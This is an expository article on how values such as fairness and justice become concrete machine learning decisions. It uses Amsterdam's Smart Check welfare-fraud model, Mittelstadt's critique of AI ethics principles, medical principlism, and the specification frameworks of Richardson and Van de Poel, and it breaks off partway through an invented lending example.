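# Turning Fairness and Justice into Everyday Machine Learning Engineering

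## What it means to turn a value into an engineering decision

In machine learning, a program derives a rule for scoring or sorting cases from past examples, whereas older software follows rules that programmers wrote by hand. Banks, employers, courts and welfare offices use such programs when they make decisions about people, and many organisations that build or buy them have promised that the programs will be fair and just. The engineers make narrower choices, such as which records the program learns from, what exactly it predicts, and how high a score must be before anyone acts on it. Since about 2016, researchers in computer science, philosophy and law have written extensively about how fairness and justice could govern those choices, and whether the attempt makes sense.

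### A threshold in Amsterdam

The city of Amsterdam built a model, Smart Check, to pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look. The model computed a risk score from 15 pieces of information about an application, and any application scoring above 0.56 was investigated further, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis of the city's code, documents and test results by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports. An investigator could demand bank statements from a flagged applicant, call them in for a meeting or visit their home, but a flag did not mean refusal. Rotterdam ran a comparable system between 2017 and 2021. Officials ranked every benefit recipient and investigated the top 10 percent, about 1,000 people on average, rather than using a fixed cutoff score, as Lighthouse Reports found in an earlier investigation.

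An engineer who has to choose between 0.56 and some other number gets no help from the instruction to be fair. A small invented case shows why. Suppose that 100 people apply, and that a thorough check would find good reason to investigate 10 of them. At a certain threshold the model flags 20 people, with these results:

| | Investigation warranted | Investigation not warranted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
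| Flagged | 8 true positives | 12 false positives | 20 |
| Not flagged | 2 false negatives | 78 true negatives | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

A "positive" here is a flag that leads to an investigation. The 12 false positives are people who did nothing wrong but are investigated anyway, and the 2 false negatives are problem cases the model missed. If the engineer raises the threshold, the model flags only 11 people, 6 rightly and 5 wrongly. Seven fewer people face a needless investigation, but the model misses two more problem cases. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much weight one gives to intruding on an honest person's affairs and how much to paying a benefit in error, and no calculation can supply those weights. A benefit paid in error can also hurt the recipient. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register entry *Researchworthiness*, Amsterdam wanted to keep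 people from receiving money they were not entitled to and then running into debt.

How serious an error is depends on what the prediction is used for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of a tool that scores prisoners for their risk of reoffending. A false positive is a grave wrong if a high score keeps someone in prison, but it may be harmless or even welcome if a high score brings an offer of helpful services.

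A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the property the model predicts, which is 10 in 100 in the table. It strongly affects how often a flag is correct. The invented model wrongly flags only 12 of the 90 people who did nothing wrong, but those 12 make up more than half of everyone it flags, because people who did nothing wrong outnumber the others nine to one. If 50 of 100 cases warranted investigation, the same model with the same error rates would flag about 47 people and be wrong about only 7. Amsterdam encountered a similar difference in base rates. More than half of the examples used to train Smart Check were labeled "investigation worthy", while city staff working without the model had flagged only around 7 percent of the beneficiary population. When the city tried the model on live applications in 2023, it flagged too many people, and Lighthouse Reports concluded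 that the threshold was probably too low. Base rates can also differ between groups, or appear to because officials have looked harder at one group, and then several plausible numerical measures of fairness cannot all be equal across the groups.

### Values, principles, norms and requirements

Four words mark the distance between the promise and the threshold.

| Term | Meaning | In the Amsterdam decision |
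|---|---|---|
| Value | Something people hold to be worth pursuing, with no instruction attached | Fairness |
| Principle | A general commitment to a value | The screening of applications should be fair |
| Norm | A rule for a kind of situation | Needless investigations should not fall more heavily on one nationality than on another |
| Requirement | A condition that this system must meet and that someone can check | On last year's applications, the shares of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged differ by at most two percentage points |

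The two-point tolerance is invented, but the norm is close to the one Amsterdam adopted. The city considered the harm done by groundless investigations and decided to spread that burden evenly. City officials also considered requiring a flag to be equally reliable for everyone, so that the same share of flagged people in each group would turn out to be innocent. They rejected this norm as too concerned with the efficiency of the model's predictions. The choice determined which group the city's first model was judged to treat worse, which was non-Dutch applicants under the adopted norm and Dutch applicants under the rejected one.

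Both norms are sincere interpretations of one principle, and logic alone cannot settle which to choose. Van de Poel (2024) observes in *Design for values* that values are too general and abstract to guide design directly, so designers have to specify them by working out what a value requires in a particular context. In *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020) use privacy as an example. In one setting, the people concerned may take privacy to include informed consent, which engineers may implement as a box that users must actively tick. In another, consent may be irrelevant. Each more specific requirement serves the more general one, but nobody can deduce it from the general one alone, and people who agree about privacy can still disagree about whether to use a tick box.

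### Choices at each step of building a model

By the time an engineer sets the threshold, earlier decisions have already shaped who is likely to score high, and most of them look technical. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) traces these decisions from the framing of the problem to the monitoring of the finished system. Most of the research it surveys concerns model training, and much less addresses framing, deployment or monitoring.

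A team has to frame its problem before it turns to any data. Amsterdam chose to predict which applications deserved investigation. With similar records, it might have tried to predict which applicants would need help with the form, and a mistaken flag would have led to an unnecessary phone call. Samir Passi and Solon Barocas, who spent six months observing a corporate data science team for *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), found that the team kept renegotiating what problem it was solving and rarely considered ethics explicitly when it did. The difficulty is partly in the wording. When Black and colleagues asked 37 students with machine learning training to analyse a use of prediction, some of those working on organ transplants described the task as deciding who *should* receive an organ, and others as predicting who *would*. A model can use hospital records to learn who would receive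 an organ, but it can learn who should receive one only if someone assumes that past allocations were right.

Next the team chooses a label, the recorded outcome that stands in for what it wants to predict. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call this choice especially critical in the *Introduction* to their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, because a skewed label is bound to skew the predictions. Many risk tools, for instance, use arrest records as a stand-in for crime, but those records also reflect police habits. Amsterdam's label was a judgement that an application had been worth investigating, and the city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation.

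Choosing which cases to collect is a separate decision from choosing how to label them. Smart Check was trained on past investigations, so it learned from data about people whom caseworkers had already found suspicious. Lighthouse Reports raises the possibility, without claiming to have shown it, that caseworkers were quicker to suspect foreigners. If they were, the model could have learned the same bias. Even data about things can leave people out. Boston collected pothole reports through a smartphone app, and the *Introduction* recounts the objection that such data reflect smartphone ownership, which is lower in poor districts and among older people.

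In training, the program fits its rule to the examples, and the engineers decide which inputs it may use and how much each example counts. Smart Check's 15 inputs did not include nationality or gender, though the designers knew that other inputs might correlate with them. When the first version wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones, the city changed the weights of the examples. Among applications worth investigating, it gave more weight to those from Western nationals and less to those from non-Western nationals, and it did the reverse among the other applications. The gap almost closed. But the city had chosen to correct only for nationality, and the model, which already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, now did so by a wider margin.

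After the threshold is set, the organisation decides at deployment what happens when the model flags an application. In Amsterdam's plan, one employee would first check whether a flagged application merited investigation, a second would investigate, and a third, in another department, would decide on the benefit. Staff would receive training and written instructions on not trusting the model too much. An office that used the same model but sent flagged applicants straight to a home visit would treat people quite differently.

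What an organisation monitors determines which harms it can notice. In its Algorithm Register entry, the city expected Smart Check to treat groups more equally than existing practice on almost every sensitive characteristic. In the live pilot, the reweighted model wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, a reversal of the original pattern that nobody has fully explained. The city saw this because it kept checking results by group. It could not tell whether caseworkers would have done better on the same applications, because the model had entirely replaced their screening during the pilot. The city shelved the project in November 2023. The pilot figures rest on totals the city computed itself, because privacy law barred it from sharing individual records. The city could not reproduce all of its earlier results, but Lighthouse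 Reports found the figures broadly in line with the city's internal reports.

### What people mean by fairness and justice

People can call any of those choices "unfair", and they can mean several things by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Justice* takes its best candidate for a core definition from Roman law: "the constant and perpetual will to render to each his due". What each person is due depends on which meaning of "unfair" is intended.

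In its most familiar sense, fairness means treating like cases alike. This rules out arbitrary treatment, such as a city investigating people according to which clerk opened the envelope, but it doesn't specify which similarities matter. The principle supports giving honest applicants of different nationalities the same risk of being flagged, since they are alike in their honesty. It also supports making a score equally good evidence about everyone who receives it. Amsterdam rejected the norm based on this second idea. The norm it adopted is close to the first, but the city counted wrongly flagged applicants as a share of all applicants in a group, not just the honest ones. Where base rates differ, groups can be equal on one of these measures and unequal on the other.

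Distributive justice concerns how benefits and burdens are shared, using a criterion such as equality, need or desert. Amsterdam applied the criterion of equality when it decided to spread wrongful investigations evenly. Someone who thought need mattered more might argue for sparing the people an investigation would hurt most, perhaps single parents or people with a psychiatric illness, even if that made rates of wrongful investigation unequal.

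Procedural justice concerns how an institution reaches its decisions, including whether it gathers reliable information, gives reasons, and lets people respond. It matters partly independently of results, and psychologists have found that people often care more about being treated fairly than about how they fare. Software can make a procedure less fair without worsening its measured results. In the chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe an American system for allocating home care that asked whether the applicant had any foot problems. An assessor entered that there were none, because the applicant was an amputee. A human reader would have seen at once that this answer was absurd, but the form had no place to explain it.

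Corrective justice asks a wrongdoer to put right the harm done to a particular victim. For a benefits office, this might mean apologizing, repaying money or deleting a false suspicion from the person's file. Lowering the error rate helps future applicants, but it does not repair the harm to someone the office has already wrongly investigated.

Writers on algorithms often use "fairness" for comparisons between people or groups and "justice" for the wider question of what people are owed, though usage varies. The difference matters in practice because a city that made groundless home visits to every group at the same rate would pass a comparison between groups but still wrong everyone it visited.

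Questions of justice therefore include whether a system should exist at all. Philosophers have long used ideals of justice to judge institutions, and sometimes to call for their abolition, and a scoring system is part of an institution. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) distinguishes legitimacy, which concerns whether a system should have power over people at all, from fairness, which concerns how it uses that power. On this view, the question of legitimacy comes first. In an example from the textbook, making face analysis equally accurate for all races does not address the fear that it will be used for oppression. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, makes a similar point about COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending that became notorious for wrongly rating Black defendants as high risk at almost twice the rate of white ones.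 Even if the two rates had been equal, Narayanan points out, one could still ask whether a state may lock people up for crimes they have not yet committed.

Smart Check divided people along the same line. In the account published by the Pulitzer Center, de Koning, on the city's side, saw progress towards a fairer and more open welfare system, while the critic de Zwart saw a danger to recipients' rights that no technical adjustment could remove. Lower error rates would not have settled their disagreement. Some proposed methods allow for such disagreement. Curto and Comim (2023), in *Fairness*, begin their procedure with a meeting at which the people affected may decide against building the system.

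### Many statements, similar words

Companies, governments and professional bodies have mostly addressed these questions by publishing principles. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, reported at least 84 such initiatives. Reviewers found that many of them had come to resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics, and a European Commission expert group chose respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Another review, which Curto and Comim take as their starting point, reduced the guidelines to transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (doing no harm), responsibility and privacy.

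Fairness is on both lists, and people agreed on the word easily in part because it doesn't commit anyone to a threshold. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes fairness, justice and equality as essentially contested concepts, the philosophers' term for ideas whose proper meaning reasonable people dispute because their moral and political views differ. They may agree on the idea in the abstract but disagree as soon as somebody has to act on it.

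People disagree about how to turn a value into an engineering decision. Mittelstadt argues that shared principles will achieve little while AI development lacks medicine's common aims, professional norms, tested methods and legal accountability. Designers in the tradition Van de Poel describes believe that people can work from value to norm to requirement, provided they argue each step openly and choose carefully what to measure. Many computer scientists prefer to define fairness as a mathematical condition that the model must satisfy. Language models produce text and are used in far too many situations for a single threshold, so their developers write values out in prose and train the models to follow them. Some critics think translating values into engineering decisions is the wrong task, because the injustice they object to lies in the institutions that use the models.

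## Mittelstadt's argument that principles are not enough

Brent Mittelstadt, a data ethicist at the Oxford Internet Institute, published his paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2019, when governments and companies were issuing many statements of principle. In a talk that the University of Oxford recorded about a week later, he said that the 84 initiatives counted in the paper had grown to more than 100, and worried that developers could now pick whichever set of principles suited them.

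Mittelstadt compares AI principles to those of medical ethics, which have had real influence. He attributes that influence to four things: common aims backed by legal duties to patients, a long professional history, tested methods for turning principles into practice, and bodies that can punish offenders. AI development lacks all four, so similar principles will probably achieve less there. Mittelstadt concludes only that principles are not enough, so they may still be useful.

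### Principlism in medicine

The medical approach, known as principlism, comes from the American ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* was first published in 1979 and is now in its eighth edition. *Principlism, Common Morality and the Normative Independence of Biomedical Ethics* (2026) calls its influence on theory and clinical practice unparalleled. The four principles are respect for autonomy (letting patients make their own decisions), beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (doing no harm) and justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theory and Bioethics* explains that each principle binds only prima facie, meaning a doctor must follow it unless another principle outweighs it in a particular case. No principle ranks above the others in advance.

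Doctors therefore have to specify principles and balance them against each other. A hospital specifies respect for autonomy when it turns the principle into a rule that surgeons must obtain consent, and then into instructions about what to explain and record. Doctors have to balance principles when, for example, parents who are Jehovah's Witnesses refuse a blood transfusion for their child, because the child's interests conflict with the parents' claim to decide. The four principles help everyone involved name the conflict, but they do not resolve it. *Medical ethics*, an introduction for doctors in the BMJ, recommends them as a common moral language but concedes that they do not provide ordered rules.

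### Aims, history and accountability

Doctors share the aim of helping the patient, even when they disagree about what health is or how best to promote it. The law reinforces that aim with fiduciary duties, which are obligations to put another person's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient. Managers of a private company owe their fiduciary duties to its shareholders, and people scored by a credit model may never deal with the firm that built it. Mittelstadt concludes that working out what a principle requires can be a cooperative search in medicine but becomes a competition between interests in AI development.

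Mittelstadt allows that public bodies may have an implicit commitment to the public, which makes Amsterdam a useful test. The city had no shareholders and wanted to treat benefit recipients better, but its officials still had to choose between conflicting norms of fairness, and a critic rejected the whole project. Shared aims don't end such disagreements, though they may make them friendlier.

Medicine can also learn from a long record of its own failures. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, told doctors to maximise benefit and minimise harm, but left little room for the patient's wishes. Respect for autonomy grew later, and the profession often changed only after disasters. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazi experiments on prisoners. In the Tuskegee study, American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades, and the scandal led to the National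 Research Act of 1974 and the Belmont Report of 1978. The report set out three principles (respect for persons, beneficence and justice) and three areas where researchers had to apply them: informed consent, the weighing of risks and benefits, and the selection of subjects.

Mittelstadt argued that AI development had no comparable history. Its practitioners come from many disciplines with different habits and obligations. The two largest computing associations, the ACM and the IEEE, had codes of ethics, but he found them short, theoretical and lacking specific norms. Learning from failure is also harder in this field. A doctor often sees what a treatment did, but an engineer who sets a threshold may never learn whose home an investigator visited because of it. In a large team, nobody may understand the whole system, and a fault can seldom be traced to one person's decision.

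The last contrast is accountability. A negligent doctor may face a malpractice suit and lose the licence to practise, whereas an engineer who breaches the ACM's code can lose ACM membership but keep working. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis of research on professional conduct, which found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only where organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them.

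### From an agreed principle to a disputed requirement

Mittelstadt's remaining premise is that AI development lacks proven methods for turning principles into practice. In medicine, doctors rarely reason explicitly from the four principles when treating patients. Hospitals write policies, ethics committees judge hard cases, and licensing boards deal with misconduct, and their decisions build up into precedents that other doctors can follow. Technology designers had their own methods for bringing values into their work, but Mittelstadt objected that researchers had tried them mainly in universities, away from commercial pressure. He also objected that the methods were procedural. They brought values and affected people into the discussion but could not show how far the finished product reflected any particular value.

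Better methods could answer those complaints, but no method could remove a further, logical problem. Suppose everyone in Amsterdam agrees that the screening of welfare applications should be fair. Their agreement fits the norm the city rejected just as well as the one it adopted, which was an even spread of needless investigations. The reason for preferring one norm to the other therefore has to come from somewhere else.

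The same thing happens one level down, between the norm and the requirement. Take the adopted norm as settled, with a tolerance of two percentage points, and consider an invented model:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applicants who did nothing wrong | 900 | 700 |
| Wrongly flagged | 70 | 70 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did nothing wrong | 7.8% | 10.0% |

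The groups are exactly equal when the engineer divides by all applicants, so the model passes. Dividing only by the applicants who did nothing wrong gives a gap of 2.2 points, and the model fails. With a tolerance of three points, it would pass either way. Someone has to choose the denominator and the tolerance, and both choices determine how much risk an honest member of Group B bears.

Mittelstadt therefore writes, "Each stage of translation and specification must be independently justified." Support can also fall from one stage to the next. For example, everyone might accept the principle, while four people in five accept each of three later choices: the norm, the measure and the tolerance. If their opinions on the three are unrelated, only about half of them accept all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). An organisation that defends its requirement by citing the unanimous support for fairness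 is therefore overstating the support for the requirement itself.

### Gallie and the contested word "fair"

Mittelstadt thinks people should not expect to close these gaps by agreeing on what fairness means, because fairness is an essentially contested concept. The philosopher Gallie (1956) introduced this idea in *Essentially Contested Concepts* and explained it with an imaginary championship in a game something like skittles. One team relies on speed, another on direction, another on swerve or spin. There are no points or judges. The champions are whoever plays best, and every team's supporters insist that their own side does. They all admire the same great team of the past and try to play as it did, but they disagree about what made it great, and no general rule could settle the matter.

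Gallie drew five conditions for an essentially contested concept from this case. The word must express approval of some achievement. The achievement must have several parts, and people must be able to rank those parts differently. Changing circumstances must be able to alter unpredictably what counts as achieving it. Each side must know that others dispute its use of the word, and must have some appreciation of their criteria. Two more conditions distinguish a real contest from people merely using one word for two unrelated things. The rivals must trace their use back to a common model, like the great team, and it must be plausible that their rivalry helps to sustain or improve the achievement.

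Social justice was one of Gallie's examples, and he thought it had only two meanings in popular use. The first is that deserving individuals receive what they have earned. The second is that people cooperate to provide the necessities of a worthwhile life, and everyone who cooperates should have such a life. Gallie found both in ordinary upbringing, since parents sometimes encourage a child to show its worth and sometimes to help the family.

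Those two readings would produce different software. Suppose a city has 50 places on a free training course and 200 unemployed applicants, and has promised to use a model that allocates the places fairly. One team takes "fair" to mean that places should go to the applicants who merit them. It trains the model on past participants, with course completion as the label, and ranks applicants by their predicted chance of finishing. Another team takes "fair" to mean that everyone willing to work should have the means to a decent living. It trains the model on applicants the city turned away, with months out of work as the label, and ranks new applicants by how long they are predicted to stay unemployed without the course.

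Suppose one applicant has a 90 percent chance of finishing but would find a job within two months anyway, while another has a 60 percent chance of finishing and would otherwise be out of work for a year. The first team's model favours the first applicant, and the second team's model favours the second. Neither team is cynical or confused, and greater accuracy would not resolve the disagreement, because the models are built to predict different things.

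Gallie admitted that none of his examples met all seven conditions precisely, and philosophers still dispute his thesis. But Mittelstadt's argument requires only that people can rationally and sincerely hold different conceptions of fairness, and that these lead to different requirements, as they do in the training course. Mittelstadt fears that the result will be moral relativism, with each company interpreting "fair" as it pleases. Gallie's account offers some protection against this. He held that such disputes, though no argument can resolve them, are "sustained by perfectly respectable arguments and evidence". Anyone who uses a contested word properly has to acknowledge the rival uses and defend their own against them. A company that calls its product fair without saying in which sense has not met either requirement.

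### Five recommendations

Mittelstadt ends with proposals, most of which are meant to give AI development what medicine already has. He asks the bodies that issue principles to define clear pathways to impact, with binding accountability structures and a process for reviewing how organisations carry the principles out. He lists eight questions to ask about any statement of principles. Some are about its origins, such as who wrote it and for whom. Others are hard to answer from many published documents: how a reader should resolve conflicting interpretations, how anyone will know whether the reader is following the statement, and what happens if the reader doesn't.

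Mittelstadt also wants "bottom-up" case studies of systems in commercial use, which a profession could use to build precedents. Companies would have to give researchers access. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Principles are no guarantee of ethical AI, says Oxford ethicist* (2019), the press release for the paper, adds that firms should disclose more about how they develop and audit their systems, and bring ethicists and social scientists into development teams.

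Mittelstadt's most drastic proposal is to license AI developers. He finds it odd that states license professions that serve the public but not the people who build systems to assist or replace those professionals. Because AI developers are so varied, he would begin with those who work on high-risk or public-sector systems, such as facial recognition for the police.

Mittelstadt's other two recommendations are to develop an ethics of organisations as well as of individual professionals, and to treat ethics as a process. He makes the first because employers constrain what engineers can do, and a code aimed at individuals leaves the business model unexamined. On the second view, disagreement about fairness is a sign that people are taking the question seriously, and a design that claims to have solved fairness has probably replaced it with something easier to compute.

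The proposals fit together less well than the premises. Engineers would have a license to lose, but a licensing board would need a standard of good practice to enforce, and Mittelstadt argues that no such standard exists. The case studies would therefore have to be developed before licensing, or at least alongside it.

### Whether the comparison idealises medicine

Mittelstadt grants that principlism has not been an unqualified success, but its record is patchier than that concession suggests. One example is the review of research on human subjects, which is among medicine's "proven" methods and is done in the United States by committees called institutional review boards. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the federal health department oversees about 2,300 of these boards and inspects few. One of the department's agencies aims for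 only three or four routine inspections a year, and at that rate it would need more than 500 years to inspect them all by itself. Penn Medicine reports that the audit also found that the two federal regulators had not assessed how effective the boards are.

These boards also face commercial pressure. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2023) took the audit as evidence of conflicts of interest and gaps in oversight, both made worse by private equity firms buying up boards. In 2019 Mittelstadt had called the commercial similarities between medicine and AI superficial, arguing that strict regulation protects patients and research participants from the pursuit of profit, but this argument depends on how well the regulation works.

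Professional self-policing has a mixed record. *Health professions education and unprofessional behaviour in the global south*, a review of research on medical training, describes the reporting of misconduct as inconsistent and largely ineffective. In one study it covers, only 16.4 percent of mistreated trainee doctors made a formal report, and about half feared for their careers. By contrast, *A case for revisiting peer review* describes an organisation where physicians reviewed each other effectively. The review committee looked at patterns of practice as well as single incidents, heard from several sources including the doctor under review, and followed a procedure that survived a court challenge.

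There is also some doubt about whether people use the four principles when they judge a case. In *The four principles*, Page (2012) asked 94 first-year psychology students in Australia to compare six medical principles in pairs (the usual four, plus truth-telling and confidentiality), and calculated how much weight each student gave to each. Avoiding harm clearly received the most weight, but the weight a student gave it did not seem to relate to their verdicts on four medical dilemmas. The participants were not clinicians, and a principlist would not have predicted a strong link, because the principles have no fixed order of importance in principlism. Still, the result fits Mittelstadt's view that institutions and precedents guide doctors from day to day more than abstract principles do.

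Bioethicists have not settled how to apply principles to particular cases. *Principlism's Balancing Act* argues that principlism lacks a theory of what makes a life go well, and cannot solve the problems of specification and balancing without one. In *Principlism, uncodifiability and the problem of specification*, Furlan examines the objection that no set of rules, however specific, can fully capture moral judgement. Beauchamp and Childress reply, in a passage that BioEdge (2025) quotes, that their principles are only starting points, which must then be specified and balanced. They have also had to answer critics who think that medical ethics is independent of ordinary morality. One is Rosamond Rhodes, who lists sixteen duties specific to medicine, according to Childress and Beauchamp's *Common Morality Principles in Biomedical Ethics* (2021). If Rhodes were right, AI developers would have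 a further reason not to borrow medicine's principles, because those principles would not explain even medicine's duties.

These points make the difference between medicine and AI one of degree rather than kind. Medicine has old, heavily used methods, some of which work and many of which nobody has tested. Still, a bad doctor can lose a licence and an injured patient can sue. If principles give uncertain guidance in medicine even with the backing of courts, committees and licensing boards, they will probably give less in AI without that backing. Medicine's weaknesses therefore don't show that principles are enough for AI.

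### What vague principles can still do

Lundgren (2023), in *In defense of ethical guidelines*, responds to Luke Munn's claim that AI ethics is useless, but much of the response also applies to Mittelstadt's argument. Lundgren argues that people who disagree on a definition of privacy still agree on many cases of it, so guidelines can start from those cases or adopt the strictest of the competing conceptions. Vagueness can even be an advantage when two measures of fairness cannot both be satisfied, because a general principle can preserve the value of fairness while a more detailed guideline requires developers to choose a measure, apply it and disclose their choice. A guideline also doesn't have to explain how to engineer a system that meets it, as long as it makes clear when a developer has done so.

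As an example, Lundgren takes a set of guidelines with more than 70 requirements. One requires developers to balance a system's performance against how well people can understand its workings, with the note that accuracy may matter more in health care and explanation more in policing. Some guidelines had therefore moved well past the vague statements that Mittelstadt criticised. But this one requires developers to balance the two "appropriately", and what counts as appropriate is still in dispute.

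The advice to adopt the strictest conception also works better for privacy than for fairness. More protection of personal data will usually satisfy people who would have accepted less. Fairness may have no strictest conception, because equalising one measure can widen the gap in another. Disclosure is more promising, and Amsterdam largely followed that advice when it chose a norm, tested its model against it and opened its records to reporters. Lundgren reasons that users who know what a developer has chosen can decide whether they want the product, but admits that this helps less where the market offers little variety. Welfare applicants have no other product to choose. Publishing the choice of norm is still valuable because it lets them see it and object to it, but the city must also justify that choice.

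Another defence of principles is that repeating them may change what the members of a profession notice and what they are ashamed of, even if no rules are derived from them. A surgeon who has absorbed respect for autonomy makes sure that the patient has understood the risks, whereas one who believes that the doctor knows best just collects the signature. Rules cannot cover every decision, and people resent rules they see no point in, so regulation should work better on engineers who already care about its aims. Mittelstadt could accept most of this, since he too thinks that codes work when they are part of an organisation's culture. Whether principles can start such a change is an open question, and the history of medicine gives reason for caution. Doctors had been repeating "do no harm" for centuries before the Tuskegee scandal, and Beauchamp and Childress published their four principles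 only after the scandal and the Act of Congress.

Even a vague principle can exclude something, since no sincere reading of "fair" permits arbitrary treatment. But whether published principles exclude anything a company wants to do depends on who writes them. The European Commission's expert group had 52 members, and Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that its industry representatives got the non-negotiable principles deleted from the guidelines. In the University of Oxford recording, Mittelstadt explains that these "red lines" would have named types of AI that nobody should develop in Europe, and he regrets losing a signal that ethics applies to businesses as well as engineers. The group had clear prohibitions available and removed them, so the fault was not vagueness.

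The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix*, a list of international principles, notes, however, that the European Union's later AI Act refers to the guidelines. The Act itself bans some practices outright. Lundgren expects guidelines to work this way, by feeding into technical standards and then into law. This is an achievement for principles, but it also supports Mittelstadt's claim that principles alone are not enough, since they gained force when legislators added penalties.

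### The premises in 2026

The premise about accountability is now the most outdated. It was somewhat overstated even in 2019, because discrimination law already covered lenders and employers who used software to make their decisions, and the AI Act of 2024 has since added duties specific to AI. The premise still holds for professional accountability. In most countries, engineers don't need a licence to build a model that scores welfare applicants, so they have no licence that could be revoked.

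The lack of common aims has changed little. Some leading AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are now public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under the law of Delaware, where both are registered, shareholders can sue to enforce that balance but users cannot, so the directors' duty is still far from the one a doctor owes a patient.

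The field has more history now than it had in 2019. COMPAS and Smart Check are documented cases that a profession could learn from, and Lighthouse Reports' work in Amsterdam is close to the bottom-up study of a real system that Mittelstadt asked for. But no body yet turns such cases into binding precedents for later teams, as a medical board can.

Mittelstadt's premise about methods has an empirical part and a logical part. Companies have since created responsible-AI jobs and adopted many tools and routines, but we need evidence to tell whether these change what engineers build. The logical part, that agreeing on a principle does not settle how to apply it, holds regardless of these developments. An engineer who can cite universal support for fairness still has to explain why the city should equalise wrongful flags among all applicants rather than among the honest ones.

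## Specifying a value step by step and choosing what to measure

One way to give that explanation is to write down every step between the value and the number, with a reason for each, so that anyone who disagrees can say which step they reject. Some philosophers of technology and some engineers think organisations can translate values like this. They think good translation depends on specifying the value until it is clear what a particular system must do, and on choosing something observable that shows whether the system does it. In their view, it never depended on deducing a requirement from a principle.

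### Richardson's account of specification

The philosopher Henry Richardson proposed specification in a 1990 article as an alternative to two familiar ways of reasoning from norms. One is deduction, in which a person applies a rule as if it had no exceptions. This fails when two rules require opposite actions. The other is balancing, in which a person judges which norm weighs more, as doctors do when two of their four principles conflict. Richardson objects that this judgement is usually intuitive, so other people have no reasoning to examine.

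Specification removes a conflict between norms by making one of them more definite. Suppose a loan officer accepts two norms, to help customers who ask for credit and not to harm customers. These conflict when a customer already deep in debt asks for a loan. The officer can rewrite the first norm as "help customers who ask for credit by offering loans they can repay without going short of necessities". The norms then no longer conflict, and the officer can apply the revised norm to later customers too.

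A rewritten norm counts as a specification only if anyone who acts on it also acts on the original, and the added detail (about who, when, how or to what end) is relevant to the original. "Help customers who ask for credit on Tuesdays" fails the second condition. Among the rewritings that meet both conditions, Richardson prefers the one that fits best with the person's other norms and considered judgements. Two careful people with different commitments can therefore specify the same norm differently.

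*Moral powers and the moral community* (Cruft, 2023) describes Richardson's later account of who may settle on a specification. First, two people work out together how one of them should respect an indefinite right that the other holds. Wider society then accepts their solution, and eventually the whole moral community ratifies it. By that standard, engineers who pick a fairness rule on their own haven't completed even the first step, because the person who holds the right took no part.

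### Van de Poel's hierarchy

In 2013 Van de Poel adapted specification to engineering with the values hierarchy, a diagram with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. His main example, according to the summary *Chapter 20 Translating Values into Design Requirements* (2023), was cages for laying hens. European law required at least 750 square centimetres per hen in the newer type of cage. Farmers provide this space to give the hen room to move, and they give it room to move for the sake of its welfare.

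Designers can read down the diagram to turn values into specific requirements, though the figure in the rule could just as well have been 700 or 900 square centimetres. They can also read up the diagram to ask what each requirement is for. If nobody can say, the requirement may be a habit, or it may serve a value that nobody wrote down, such as keeping costs low.

A lower item can be "for the sake of" a higher one in two ways, which need different support. It may be a means to the higher item, as a clear consent form is a means to an informed decision. The designer then needs evidence that it works. Or it may be part of the higher item, as having space is arguably part of a hen's welfare. In that case the designer needs an argument about what welfare is.

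Before specifying a value, designers have to choose a conception of it. Van de Poel's example is a health app that must respect privacy. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little as possible and delete it after a time. If it means control, the app needs a database of each user's decisions about sharing, and a way to revise them. If it means that information should flow only where people find it fitting, for example to a doctor but not an employer, the designers have to build those limits into the app. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven (2023), in *Design for values and conceptual engineering*, argue that people often overlook how much the requirements depend on this choice, and a commentary by Delft Design for Values (2018) found that Van de Poel's 2013 paper had undervalued the choice.

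### An invented lender

Suppose a lender that makes small personal loans has promised to lend fairly and uses a model to decide whom to approve. Its team fills in the hierarchy from the top. No entry in the middle column was logically required, and the last column gives an alternative for each.

| Level | What the lender chooses | What it could have chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Fairness | Profit alone |
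| Conception | Treating like cases alike | Putting those in greatest need first |
| Norm | Applicants equally able to repay should have the same chance of a loan, whatever their ethnic group | They should pay the same interest rate, or have the same chance whatever their age |
| Measure of ability to repay | Income covers essential spending and the instalments for the whole term | A clean record on earlier loans |
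| Requirement | Over a year, approval rates among applicants able to repay differ by at most three percentage points between any two groups | One point, five points, or a ratio instead of a difference |

A lender can learn whether applicants repay only by lending to them, so its repayment records leave out everyone it refused, the people the norm is meant to protect. The team therefore assesses affordability for every applicant. Lending to a random sample of the people the model would refuse would have given better evidence, but it would have left some of them with debts they couldn't pay.

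Suppose 1,000 people apply from group A and 1,000 from group B. The affordability check finds that 800 applicants in group A and 600 in group B can repay. The model approves 720 of the 800, or 90 percent, and 510 of the 600, or 85 percent. The gap is five percentage points, so the model fails.

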